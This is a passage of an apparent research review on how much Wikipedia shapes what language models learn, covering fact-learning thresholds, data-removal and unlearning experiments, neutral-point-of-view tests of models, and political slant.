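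A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training text. It began to improve steadily above 30%, and at 40% it got about 40% of the facts right. Similarly, a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, got only 0.45% of the facts right when biographies made up 30% of the text, even after about 75 passes over them. Random guessing would have got 0.44%. At 40%, the model got about 80% right.

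To test whether the models just needed more training, Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the smaller model for 16 times as long and the larger one for four times as long. Going by the size of the datasets, each biography came up about 3,200 times for the smaller model and 200 times for the larger one. (The paper gives these two numbers the other way round.) Both models had still learned almost nothing about the invented people, so a few extra passes over a source don't necessarily make it influential.

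Larger models need a smaller share. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump at shares below 5% in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but they used far fewer biographies and very short training runs, so these shares aren't directly comparable with the others.

They attribute this to a model's limited room, which training fills with whatever reduces the average prediction error most. Web text always has more patterns to learn, from grammar to common facts, but the model learns the most useful ones first, so as a model grows, each extra bit of room used for web text reduces the error by less. A rare fact becomes worth storing only when it reduces the error by more than the next web pattern would.

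In the simplest version, the error on web text falls with the model's capacity M as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. The gain from one more unit of capacity is then proportional to M^(−α−1). The gain from storing a fact is proportional to f, the fact's frequency in the whole training text. When the facts make up a small part of the mixture, the model learns one only if

f > constant / M^(α+1)

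For the web pages in these experiments, Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They then measured the threshold directly in models with 70 million to 410 million parameters and found an exponent of 1.152, reasonably close to the prediction. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about fourteen times as rare.

How often a model sees each fact in a source depends on the source's share of the training data and on how many facts the source contains. Gu and colleagues showed this by deleting biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 410-million-parameter model learned nothing from the full set of 1.28 million. When the researchers deleted half the biographies and kept the share at 20%, each remaining one appeared twice as often, and the model learned about three quarters of the remaining facts. When they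 kept 62.5% of the biographies instead, it learned almost nothing.

### What this means for a source at 0.04%

Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.042% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, far below any of these thresholds. The models in the experiments were far smaller than Olmo 3, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but the formula allows a rough estimate.

At a share of 30%, where the 70-million-parameter model started to learn, each biography came up about once every 107 million tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, or 457 times as many. If the measured exponent holds over that whole range, its threshold is one appearance every

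107 million × 457^1.152 ≈ 124 billion tokens

or about 44 appearances in a run of 5.5 trillion tokens. Starting from the 410-million-parameter model gives about 100 appearances. A statement found only in a single Wikipedia article came up about 0.63 times on average in the official copy. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the statement is still too rare to learn.

The exact number is doubtful, partly because it is extrapolated far beyond the models Gu and colleagues measured. Their facts were also arbitrary, whereas a real person's name and profession often hint at where and when they lived. Gu and colleagues warn that the jump may be less obvious for a mixed source such as Wikipedia, because its simple facts and scientific theories may have different thresholds. The theory also assumes that the model has trained long enough to fill its capacity, which makes it a poor guide to GPT-3,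 a much larger model trained on much less text.

Still, the estimate suggests that a Wikipedia article adds little to what a model like Olmo 3 learns about a fact that dozens of other web pages mention. If no other page mentions the fact, the model probably won't learn it from Wikipedia either. Wikipedia would matter most when a fact is just below the threshold, and when copies, paraphrases and news stories repeat what its articles say.

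The threshold is another reason to doubt that Olmo 3's automatic search, which used 30-million-parameter models, could measure Wikipedia's value. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model may learn nothing from a source that would help a large one.

### Real biographies from Wikipedia

Gu and colleagues repeated part of the work with real text. They collected Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people and added ten paraphrases of each opening paragraph, for a total of 453 million tokens. They then continued training a partly trained model with 410 million parameters on a mixture that was 10% biographies. They tested whether the model could give a person's year and month of birth when given their name and occupation.

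The model learned slowly, even though training made about seven passes over the collection and each pass included eleven versions of each biography's opening paragraph. Deleting half of the biographies quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned, with the collection's share of the training data unchanged. Keeping all the biographies and adding compact lines with only a name, a birth date and an occupation worked even better. With enough of these lines, the model learned about 20 times as many birth dates as before, again at the same share.

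So a developer can increase how much a model learns from Wikipedia without increasing Wikipedia's share of the training data, or increase that share and gain very little. This is evidence against premise 2 as a general rule, though it comes from one small model and one kind of fact.

### Adding and removing documents

The biography experiments inserted a block of text that would not normally be there. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, edited the training text that a real model had used. They worked with OLMo 2, whose developers released the training data in order, along with copies of the model from many points during training. The procedure has four steps:

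1. Find a point in training at which the model has just learned a set of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
2. Search the batch of text immediately before that point for documents likely to have taught them, for instance those that mention both Paris and France.
3. Replace these documents with unrelated ones.
4. Go back to the earlier copy of the model, train it on the edited batch, and compare it with a copy that trained on the original.

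This is close to the definition of transmission, because only the edited documents differ between the two models. Even so, the researchers had to repeat each run several times, because results varied slightly even when the text and its order were identical.

Replacing the documents that mentioned both names reduced the number of target facts that models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters learned. But accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. Nadkarni and colleagues suppressed learning completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17% and 44% of the batch. Adding relevant documents made the model learn facts earlier, though again not all of them.

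The results were similar for harder questions, where the researchers used search methods to find relevant documents. After they replaced the best matches, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a selected set of exam-style questions fell from 85% to 47%. In the experiments with pairs of names, scores on other facts barely changed, so the edits weren't simply damaging the model.

These experiments show that documents about a fact help a model learn it, but that the model can usually learn it in other ways too. It may learn the fact from earlier documents, or by connecting texts that mention Paris and France separately. Nadkarni and colleagues selected documents by content, regardless of source, so the experiments don't isolate Wikipedia's contribution. The experiments also covered only a small part of early training, which was too short to show whether a model would relearn a suppressed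 fact later.

Their method would suit Wikipedia. A researcher could replace only the Wikipedia documents about a set of subjects, keep all the other web pages about those subjects, and measure how much the model loses.

### Removing Wikipedia from the mixture

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of Wikipedia as a whole in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They divided the sources in the Pile into nine groups, then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full collection and nine more on versions that each left out one group. They gave every model some additional training in answering questions and tested it on 27 datasets. The table shows how five of the nine removals changed the results relative to the model trained on everything.

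| Removed group | Text removed | Questions based on Wikipedia | Average of all question groups | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −1.3 | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −3.5 | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 6.9% | −2.0 | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| Legal texts | 9.0% | −2.7 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −3.2 | −4.8 | −2.1 |

Removing Wikipedia reduced the average score by 0.3, about as much as its size would suggest. That is 0.14 for each percent of text removed, compared with 0.18 for Common Crawl and 0.39 for books. Even on questions based on Wikipedia, the score fell less without Wikipedia than without books or Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues suggest a general explanation, that large, varied sources already cover much of what a specialised source contains. Some of the overlap is probably copied Wikipedia articles.

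The small average hides large, odd differences. Without Wikipedia, scores fell by 4.4 on common-sense questions but rose by 7.2 on contrast sets, which are test questions changed slightly to expose models' mistakes. It's hard to see why an encyclopedia would make a model that much worse at contrast sets. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so much of this may be chance, and the 0.3 could be too.

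In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues took C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and removed the 27% that a quality filter rated most similar to Wikipedia and books. The average score fell by 3.1, and the score on Wikipedia-based questions by 5.0, much more than when they removed Wikipedia from the Pile. The two experiments used different collections, and removing 27% of the text is a bigger change than removing 2%. But the results fit the idea that Wikipedia could affect a model more through its use as a standard for filtering than through its own articles.

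### Making a model forget Wikipedia

Retraining a large model without one source is expensive. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) instead took Meta's Llama 2, an already trained model with 7 billion parameters, and made it forget 48 datasets, including Wikipedia, one at a time.

The method runs training in reverse on the chosen text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Whenever the model starts to get worse at other text too, the researchers train it normally on samples of that other text until it recovers. They stop when the model predicts the chosen text as badly as it originally predicted the same text cut into pieces and shuffled.

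As a check, the researchers made the model forget only Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Its perplexity on those articles rose from 5.6 to 28.1. On physics articles it roughly doubled, while on history articles it rose from 5.4 to 6.1. The forgetting was therefore fairly selective, and outside mathematics it affected related subjects most.

When the model forgot all of Wikipedia, one of the clearest losses was in handling long texts. Zhao and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that Wikipedia helps a model connect different languages, because its language editions cover many of the same subjects. They single out books as a strong influence on a wide range of abilities.

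However, making a model forget Wikipedia this way probably removes more than Wikipedia added. The researchers train the model until an article is as hard to predict as shuffled fragments of one. A model never trained on Wikipedia would still have learned English from other text, so it would surely predict the article better than the fragments. Their results are therefore better evidence about which abilities depend on Wikipedia-like text than about what a developer would lose by leaving Wikipedia out.

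### Giving a model more Wikipedia

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how well T5, a Google model trained mainly on C4 to fill in missing pieces of text, answered questions from memory. Two of their three tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, draw on Wikipedia for answers, so the researchers continued T5's training on English Wikipedia. This had almost no effect on the scores. They suspected that T5 had already seen many Wikipedia articles in C4.

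Roberts and colleagues also trained a new model on Wikipedia alone, for up to a trillion tokens, or hundreds of passes. It did much worse than the original model. They think Wikipedia was too small and the model overfitted to it.

T5 learned more facts from extra training on Wikipedia only when the training concentrated on them. Researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and hid a name or a date in each one. After this training, the largest model's score on TriviaQA's official test rose from 52.5 to 61.6. Hiding random pieces of the same sentences brought no significant improvement.

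The questions and answers in Olmo 3's midtraining also concentrate on such details. But they come with the passage that contains the answer, so they encourage memorisation less than T5's training, which often required the model to fill in a missing name from memory.

### The claim that models need Wikipedia

People at Wikimedia describe Wikipedia's effect as much larger. Lane Becker, president of Wikimedia LLC, told IBM Think that every large language model uses Wikipedia and that the ones that leave it out "don't function nearly as well without Wikipedia data". These claims conflict, because if every model uses Wikipedia, there are none without it to compare. Becker also has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company, a subsidiary of the Wikimedia Foundation, sells businesses convenient access to Wikipedia's content.

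In a blog post quoted in The Decoder's *Wikipedia calls for fair licensing as AI companies rely on its content*, the Foundation similarly claimed that when developers try to omit Wikipedia, the answers are "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable". eWeek's *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay* repeated the claim, attributing it to what "studies show". Neither Becker's remark nor the Foundation's sentence includes a measurement.

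The available experiments neither support nor refute the claim as it applies to training. Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia, Roberts and colleagues added more of it, and both found almost no change in average performance. But both left copies of Wikipedia in the web text and used models that are old and small by today's standards.

Becker may also have been thinking of chatbots that look things up on Wikipedia as they answer. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and elsewhere in the interview he talks about AI companies that constantly fetch information from Wikipedia's servers. A chatbot that can't open the relevant article may well give a worse answer, and it can't cite the article. "Less verifiable" fits that situation better than it fits pretraining.

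### Learning which sources to rely on

A model could learn more from a sentence in Wikipedia than from the same sentence elsewhere. If statements in one recognisable style usually agree with the rest of the training text, and statements in another style often don't, a model can make better predictions by relying more on the first style. If Wikipedia's style is one of the more reliable ones, Wikipedia could have more influence than its token count suggests.

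In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on made-up names for famous people. The model first read definitions, such as one saying that a nonsense word stood for Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the person behind the word. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and those with another tag didn't. The model then read new definitions with either tag and no questions. When the researchers asked about the new words, the model made better use of the definitions with the reliable tag, even though nobody had told it what the tags meant.

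In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that mixing invented biographies with useless text sharply reduced how many facts a model stored. Putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of the biographies recovered much of the loss. The model had apparently learned to store more from documents with this label.

Both experiments used artificial text and a perfectly clear label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Tianyu Gao, Alexander Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes MeCo, a method closer to normal training. MeCo puts each real web page's address before its text for most of the training run and omits the addresses at the end. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the usual performance with a third less data. Adding wikipedia.org to a prompt after training also made the model's output less harmful.

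That last result shows that a model can associate a web address with a style of writing and use that style when the address appears. It doesn't show that the model favours Wikipedia's claims when other sites contradict them. Most developers also don't describe putting addresses in their training text, so an ordinary model would have to recognise Wikipedia by its layout and style. It probably can, but it might then give the same weight to web pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style.

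A direct test would train a model on conflicting claims about invented subjects, some written as Wikipedia articles and others as forum posts, with both kinds appearing equally often. If the model's answers later matched the articles more than the posts, researchers could say that Wikipedia's influence depends on more than the number of times its text appears.

### From facts to habits

Almost all of these experiments measure what a model knows or can do, but two come closer to measuring how it behaves. In the Pile experiment, toxic output rose more when Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia than when they removed any other group. Most of the change came from harmless prompts, where the toxicity measure rose from 45.4 to 49.4. Wikipedia contains about half as much profanity as the Pile on average, so a model trained without it could plausibly write less politely. This was again a single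 run, and a model that avoids profanity isn't necessarily neutral.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested gender stereotypes. OLMo 2 was better at identifying whom a pronoun referred to when the person's gender matched the stereotype of their profession. When the researchers swapped male and female pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant professions and briefly retrained the model, the bias became smaller. The model had learned this bias from a pattern spread over many documents, none of which stated it as a fact.

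A model would have to learn an editorial habit in a similar way, and the threshold for facts doesn't rule that out. A botanist's birthplace may appear in one article, but editors attribute opinions to named people in millions of articles. Olmo 3's 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks are plenty for learning how an encyclopedia article handles a disagreement. But as with premise 4, a model that has learned the habit may still not use it when answering a user's question. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to repeat these removals and ask the models about disputes instead of birth dates.

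## Neutral point of view: whether models learn the rule

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy (NPOV) applies to every article, so a model could plausibly learn it as a habit. The model is most likely to pick up the articles' calm tone, but that is only half of the policy. The other half is due weight, which means giving each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. Most tests of language models don't measure due weight. In existing tests, models readily remove loaded words but often disagree with Wikipedia's editors about which words are loaded. Some models also write far more neutral text when the rule is in their prompt, which suggests that they don't follow it by default.

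### Neutral tone, due weight and equal time

People use "neutral" to mean at least three different things. One example is the question of whether the United States should lower its drinking age from 21 to 18. Suppose most researchers credit the limit of 21 with reducing road deaths, a few credit safer cars instead, and commentators are evenly split on whether the limit is fair to adults.

An answer could be neutral only in tone: "The minimum drinking age in the United States is 21. Americans may vote and join the army at 18, and most countries let people drink at that age. Supporters of a change describe the present limit as inconsistent." The wording is calm and the one opinion is attributed, but the answer leaves out every argument for the limit.

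An answer that gives equal time might read: "Supporters of a lower age say the limit is unfair to adults and that safer cars explain the fall in road deaths. Opponents say the limit protects young people and explains the fall." Each side gets one sentence, and the reader can't tell that most research on road deaths supports the opponents.

An answer that follows due weight would give more weight to the majority finding on road deaths but treat both sides of the fairness debate equally, because the sources mostly agree about the deaths and are split about fairness. It might read, "Most studies find that the drinking age limit has reduced road deaths, although a few researchers credit safer cars. Commentators disagree about whether this justifies denying alcohol to people who can vote."

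Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires both a neutral tone and due weight, but not equal time for opposing views. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou et al., 2025), a guide written mostly by Wikimedia Foundation staff, stresses that the policy doesn't require a middle ground either. An article may be quite negative about its subject if the reliable sources are. For example, calling someone a dictator can be biased in one article but an accurate summary of the sources in another.

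A calm tone alone is weak evidence that a model learned its manner from Wikipedia, because textbooks and government reports have a calm tone too. An assistant that always gives both sides equal space isn't following Wikipedia's rule, even if it sounds like an encyclopedia. Giving each view due weight would be better evidence of Wikipedia's influence, though still not proof.

Due weight is also much harder to measure than tone, which can be checked one sentence at a time. To check due weight, a researcher has to list the claims in a whole article, estimate how prominent each one is in reliable sources, and decide which sources to count. Johnson and colleagues note that most quantitative research on Wikipedia's neutrality therefore looks only at tone. The tests of language models have the same limitation.

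### What finished articles leave out

An article usually becomes neutral through argument. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, cite earlier research that describes neutrality on Wikipedia as more a process than an end result. Over three years, editors of the article on clean coal technology made 142 rewrites of 39 facts. Another study they cite estimated that 40% of Wikipedia edits go into coordination among editors, such as reaching consensus.

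Little of this is visible in the finished text. For example, editors might cut an article's coverage of a minority view from two paragraphs to two lines because only one journal supported it. The finished article would not mention the cut or the reason for it, so a model trained on the article would get only the shorter version.

A model could still work out something like the rule. It also trains on many of the newspapers and journals that editors rely on, and if views that are common there get more space in articles, learning how common each view is would help it predict the articles. But it could predict them equally well by learning what Wikipedia says about each subject separately.

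The edit history has much more of the missing information. For *It's All Relative*, Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) collected 895,957 pairs of article versions from the history of English Wikipedia. Each pair shows an article just before and just after an edit that an editor had justified by neutrality. Both versions cover the same subject and mostly the same facts, so their differences show what the editor objected to. The researchers checked 100 of these edits by hand and judged that 82 had reduced bias and the other 18 had done no significant harm.

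Training data mostly lacks such pairs. Developers usually keep the current text of each article and drop earlier versions and the talk pages where editors argue about it. The Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues' collection of openly licensed text, includes talk pages, but only their latest versions. A web crawl can pick up Wikipedia's policy pages, but these state the rule and omit most of the decisions that apply it.

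Training on finished articles could still help, by giving a model a more even tone than most of the people who wrote them. Suresh and colleagues cite a study which found that articles converge on a common standard of neutral language even though individual editors don't change their own style. The articles improve because other people correct them.

Training a model on editors' corrections of biased sentences may not add much to what it already knows about tone. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *On the effective transfer of knowledge from English to Hindi Wikipedia*, trained a small Llama 3 model on about 12,000 pairs of biased and neutral sentences and compared it with the same model without this training. With a few examples in the prompt, both models produced rewrites that were about equally close to the editors' versions.

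### Detecting biased edits

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran the most detailed test of models against editors' judgements. They used the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which pairs sentences that editors changed for neutrality between 2004 and 2019 with the corrected versions. The corpus covers only biased language, so the test does not measure how well models apply due weight.

In the first task, a model had to classify a single edit as biased or neutral. Half of the edits were biased, so guessing would get 50%. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, a model from the French company Mistral. They tested each model with three prompts: a minimal one, Wikipedia's guidelines word for word, and the guidelines plus a description of the kinds of biased language in the dataset. They used each prompt both with ten labelled examples on the same topic and with none, and tested each of the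 18 combinations on 300 edits.

Average accuracy was 58%. The best combination, GPT-4 with Wikipedia's guidelines and no examples, reached 63%. None of the three models did significantly better with one prompt than with another, so not having the text of the policy doesn't explain their errors. More elaborate prompts, including ones that asked the model to reason step by step, didn't help either.

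The models also made different mistakes. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the edits biased, while Mistral-Medium too often labeled biased edits neutral. GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often. If all three had learned the same standard of neutral language from Wikipedia, they would probably err in the same direction. The differences are therefore some evidence against a shared standard, at least on wording and for models of that generation.

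Accuracy depended heavily on single words. The models easily identified bias in a sentence that praised a character's "brilliant demonstration" of an idea, but they did badly when there was no such obvious word. They also flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4's output described this as an opinion stated as fact, but the sentence had correctly attributed the opinion to the advertisement.

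A low score on this task is weaker evidence against a model than it seems, because each label is the judgement of one editor, who could see the whole article while the model saw only the edit. The sentences labelled neutral are corrected versions, which another editor might still object to. In an older study, crowdworkers correctly picked out the biased word in an edit only 37% of the time. No panel of experienced editors took the test, so it's unclear what a good score would be. On the other hand, the models had probably trained on many of the corrected sentences, which should have made the task easier.

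### Rewriting biased edits

In the second task, the researchers asked GPT-4 to make 200 biased edits neutral. It either rewrote the edit directly or wrote a critique first and used the critique to revise the edit. The second method was adapted from constitutional AI, in which developers give a model explicit rules to guide its behaviour. The researchers tested each method with and without an instruction to change only what was necessary.

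They then compared the words that GPT-4 removed with those that Wikipedia's editors had removed:

precision = words removed by both / words removed by GPT-4

recall = words removed by both / words removed by the editor

| Method | Told to change only what was necessary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrite | No | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Direct rewrite | Yes | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Critique, then rewrite | No | 0.29 | 0.89 |
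| Critique, then rewrite | Yes | 0.36 | 0.82 |

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. Excluding very common words, it added or removed about 14 words per edit, compared with fewer than four for the editors. GPT-4 added more words than it deleted, while the editors mostly deleted.

For instance, an editor fixed a sentence about a language in Java by deleting the word "unfortunately". GPT-4 deleted it too, but also reworded much of the rest. Elsewhere, after writing a critique, it changed the description of Mathew Brady from a "noted" photographer to one "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral. But sometimes GPT-4 was arguably stricter than the editor. In a sentence about a clinic offering herbal medicine, the editor changed the claim that it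 "can treat" many conditions to "treats", which sounds more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat".

Ashkinaze and colleagues also showed pairs of rewrites to 147 crowdworkers in the United States, without saying which came from GPT-4. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They had to choose one version, but the preference also appeared in a pilot that allowed ties. Participants in the pilot called the two versions comparable in 21% of cases and otherwise preferred GPT-4's by a similar margin.

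The crowdworkers represent Wikipedia's readers, not its editors. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences taught GPT-4 to write text that people in general like. Its many small improvements to grammar and style may have made sentences seem more neutral than they were.

*LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), an interview study, found that editors often see chatbot text break the neutrality policy by sounding too positive or promotional. Editors also complained that it cites commercial websites that exist to attract clicks. The promotional tone is more likely to come from advertising on the web, or from post-training that rewards pleasing answers, than from Wikipedia.

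### Putting the rule in the prompt

*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) gave newer models a related test. It used 107 cases, dated 2020 to 2024, from the noticeboard where Wikipedia's editors discuss neutrality disputes. Each case had a sentence that editors had flagged and a description of what was wrong with it. The models had to rewrite the sentence, and another model judged whether the rewrite fixed the problem.

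DeepSeek-V4 fixed 33% of the sentences with none of the policy's rules in its prompt. The researchers broke the policy down into more than a hundred instructions, each with a condition and an action, such as attributing a disputed description to a named source. With all of these in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 64%. A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, improved from 6.5% to 63%. Giving the models only the instructions that applied to the sentence raised both scores slightly more.

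Qwen's 6.5% probably understates how well it learned the rule. The researchers counted any rewrite more than 98% similar to the original as a failure. Qwen got nearly perfect marks for fluency and for preserving the content, which would fit with it returning most sentences unchanged. It may not have recognized the sentences as biased, or it may just tend to make few edits. The scores also come mainly from a model, though two people checked 40 cases and ranked the main methods in the same order.

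Even so, two models that performed very differently without the instructions performed almost equally well with them. Much of what they needed for the task came from the prompt. In the detection task, the policy text had made no significant difference, perhaps because the models were older, or because concrete instructions are easier to follow than a policy page. Neither experiment tests due weight across an article, since Sun and colleagues kept only cases with a problem confined to one sentence.

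The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered less in a study of models as judges. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports an audit in which several models rated the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's models. The prompt defined neutrality along the lines of Wikipedia's policy. To check that this definition didn't unfairly favour Wikipedia, the researchers varied the wording of the prompt, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same on a five-point scale.

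The ratings may have been the same across prompts because the models already had a standard for neutral encyclopedia articles that doesn't depend on a prompt's exact wording, or because the prompts were so similar. A model that can recognise a neutral article may still not write neutrally when a user asks about abortion or tariffs. Johnson and colleagues advise caution in using models to judge Wikipedia, partly because nearly all commercial models have been trained on it.

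### Training a model to give neutral answers

In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tried to make Google's PaLM 2 model answer contested questions neutrally. Four writers read Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy and wrote 300 answers, some neutral and some deliberately slanted, to questions on 89 controversial subjects. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as neutral.

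Several of these answers were about the drinking age. One was calm but argued only for lowering it, much like the tone-only answer above, and scored 2. Another gave each side two sentences and scored 4. A longer one with more detail about both positions scored 4.33.

The training had three steps:

1. Train PaLM 2 to imitate the 132 best answers.
2. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' scores from all 300 answers.
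3. Let PaLM 2 write new answers and adjust it towards those to which the reward model gives high scores. This is reinforcement learning.

Throughout, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added numbers and left the rest of the model unchanged. This "parameter-efficient" training kept the model from fitting too closely to so few examples. They tested the result on 1,190 questions, including questions on 30 subjects that were not in the training examples. Google's Gemini 1.5 graded the answers. On the 300 original answers, it had agreed with the human annotators 95% of the time.

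PaLM 2 gave neutral answers to 40% of the questions on the 89 training subjects. Starting the prompt with a short paragraph containing Wikipedia's definition of a neutral point of view raised that to 81%. With both the paragraph and the training, the figure was 99% on both the training subjects and the new ones. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones, but because the tasks differ, only comparisons within a row are very informative.

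| Model and task | No rule in the prompt | Rule in the prompt | Special training and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, detecting biased edits | 59% | 63% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4, rewriting biased sentences | 33% | 64% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B, rewriting biased sentences | 6.5% | 63% | not tested |
| PaLM 2, answering contested questions | 40% | 81% | 99% |

The 40% does not by itself show that pretraining taught PaLM 2 very little about neutrality, because six of the ten question templates favoured a side, and some asked for arguments on one side only. When a user opposed online anonymity and asked for arguments against it, PaLM 2 listed them, even with the definition in its prompt. The grader checked for all the significant views, so an answer that gave the user what they had asked for could be marked as biased.

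The jump from 40% to 81% is more informative. One paragraph can't teach a model how to summarise both sides of a dispute, so PaLM 2 must already have been able to do it. The 300 examples probably also made an existing skill more consistent, since the improvement carried over fully to subjects they didn't cover. PaLM 2 could have learned it from Wikipedia, but also from school essays, news reports or websites that list pros and cons. In terms of premise 4, it had learned to write neutrally but often didn't do so without a prompt.

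The trained model didn't learn Wikipedia's rule either. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted people on every side to feel represented, so they didn't rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. A peer-reviewed study and a widespread moral belief could count equally. They acknowledge that this contrasts starkly with the aim of an encyclopedia. They also left out subjects with a scientific consensus, where due weight and equal time differ most. The result is closer to equal time than to due weight, even though the writers had studied Wikipedia's policy and the prompt quoted it.

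Wikipedia influenced this model through the policy page that the writers and annotators read. The page could have had this effect even without the Wikipedia articles in PaLM 2's pretraining data.

### Post-training as a rival explanation

Companies have their own reasons to want balanced answers, since a chatbot that takes sides will annoy many of its users. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its account of even-handedness, have published how they want their assistants to handle contested questions. If post-training successfully rewards this behaviour, the assistant will sound balanced whether or not its pretraining data included Wikipedia. If a published rule used wording close to Wikipedia's, that would suggest its drafters knew the policy or had reached the same idea independently, but it would not show what the model learned from articles.

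The PaLM 2 experiment makes this explanation quite plausible. With 300 examples, the model went from 40% neutral answers to 94% without any reminder in the prompt, and a company with far more examples should be able to do the same. Post-training could also explain why different companies' assistants answer in a similar manner, since the companies face similar complaints.

Still, post-training builds on skills the model already has. Without the first step, imitating the best answers, reinforcement learning brought PaLM 2 to only 49%. Pretraining on Wikipedia might make balanced answers easier to bring out, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing models trained with and without Wikipedia.

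Olmo 3 would suit a first test because its developers released the model from each stage of training. Researchers could put the same contested questions to the base model and to the finished assistant. For the base model, they would have to frame the questions as something like letters to a newspaper's advice column, because the format of an encyclopedia entry would itself prompt balanced answers. If only the assistant gave balanced answers, post-training would be the likely cause. If the base model gave them too, the next step would be to train a copy without Wikipedia.

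### Which reading of the policy

Editors' understanding of NPOV has also changed. According to Johnson and colleagues, editors were still working out the rules on sources, content, audience and tone in Wikipedia's early years, and the policies have stabilised only more recently. Practice has kept changing too, and the number of uncited sentences on English Wikipedia has fallen steadily over the past ten years. Research cited by Suresh and colleagues found that editors often clash over how to interpret the policy, and that even a written rule like this one can stay open to revision for a long time.

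A download from one day therefore contains text written under several versions of the rule. An article on a busy subject may reflect last month's discussion, while one on a minor nineteenth-century politician may still consist mostly of sentences someone wrote in 2008. Mirror sites can preserve even older versions of both articles. A model that learned neutrality from all this text would learn a mixture of interpretations of the rule, probably weighted toward recent ones on subjects where editors are most active.

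This also affects how to score a model. The corrections in the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus span 15 years, so even a model that had learned today's reading perfectly would lose marks for disagreeing with some of the older labels. The noticeboard cases that Sun and colleagues used are more recent, but there are only 107. To find out which reading a model had learned, researchers could look for kinds of dispute that editors settled differently in 2006 and 2020, then ask the model to settle new disputes of those kinds.

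## Political slant: whether models take it from Wikipedia

English Wikipedia's articles on American politics lean slightly left by most measures, and so do the answers of many language models. Wikipedia may contribute to the models' lean, but there is little evidence that it is a major cause. Text collections that contain almost no Wikipedia lean left too. Researchers have also mostly measured different things, looking at how Wikipedia describes politicians and at which policies the models support.

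### Phrases from Congress

The oldest measure of political slant counts how often an article uses each party's favored phrases. Democrats in Congress, for example, tend to say "estate tax" and Republicans "death tax". Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, scored about 28,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics this way. Articles from the first years leaned Democratic on average, and the lean shrank over the next decade. This happened mainly because people added new articles that leaned the other way, while most existing articles kept roughly the slant they started with. By the end of the period, the average article was close to the middle, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased* (2012).

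Wikipedia's articles can average out near the political center even if many of them are slanted. A model could learn a slant on taxes from one article and the opposite slant on gun control from another, and it would then lean in different directions depending on the question.

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles with articles on the same subjects in Encyclopædia Britannica, which relies on experts. Wikipedia's articles leaned more Democratic overall, but the difference was significant in only four of 23 topics. They leaned more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

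Much of the overall difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, which left more room in Wikipedia for partisan phrases. Per word, the result reversed, with both encyclopedias leaning Democratic but Wikipedia slightly less. The per-word figure is more relevant to training, because a source's weight depends on how many tokens it has, not how many articles. By this measure, replacing Wikipedia with the same amount of text from Britannica would make the training data lean slightly more Democratic.

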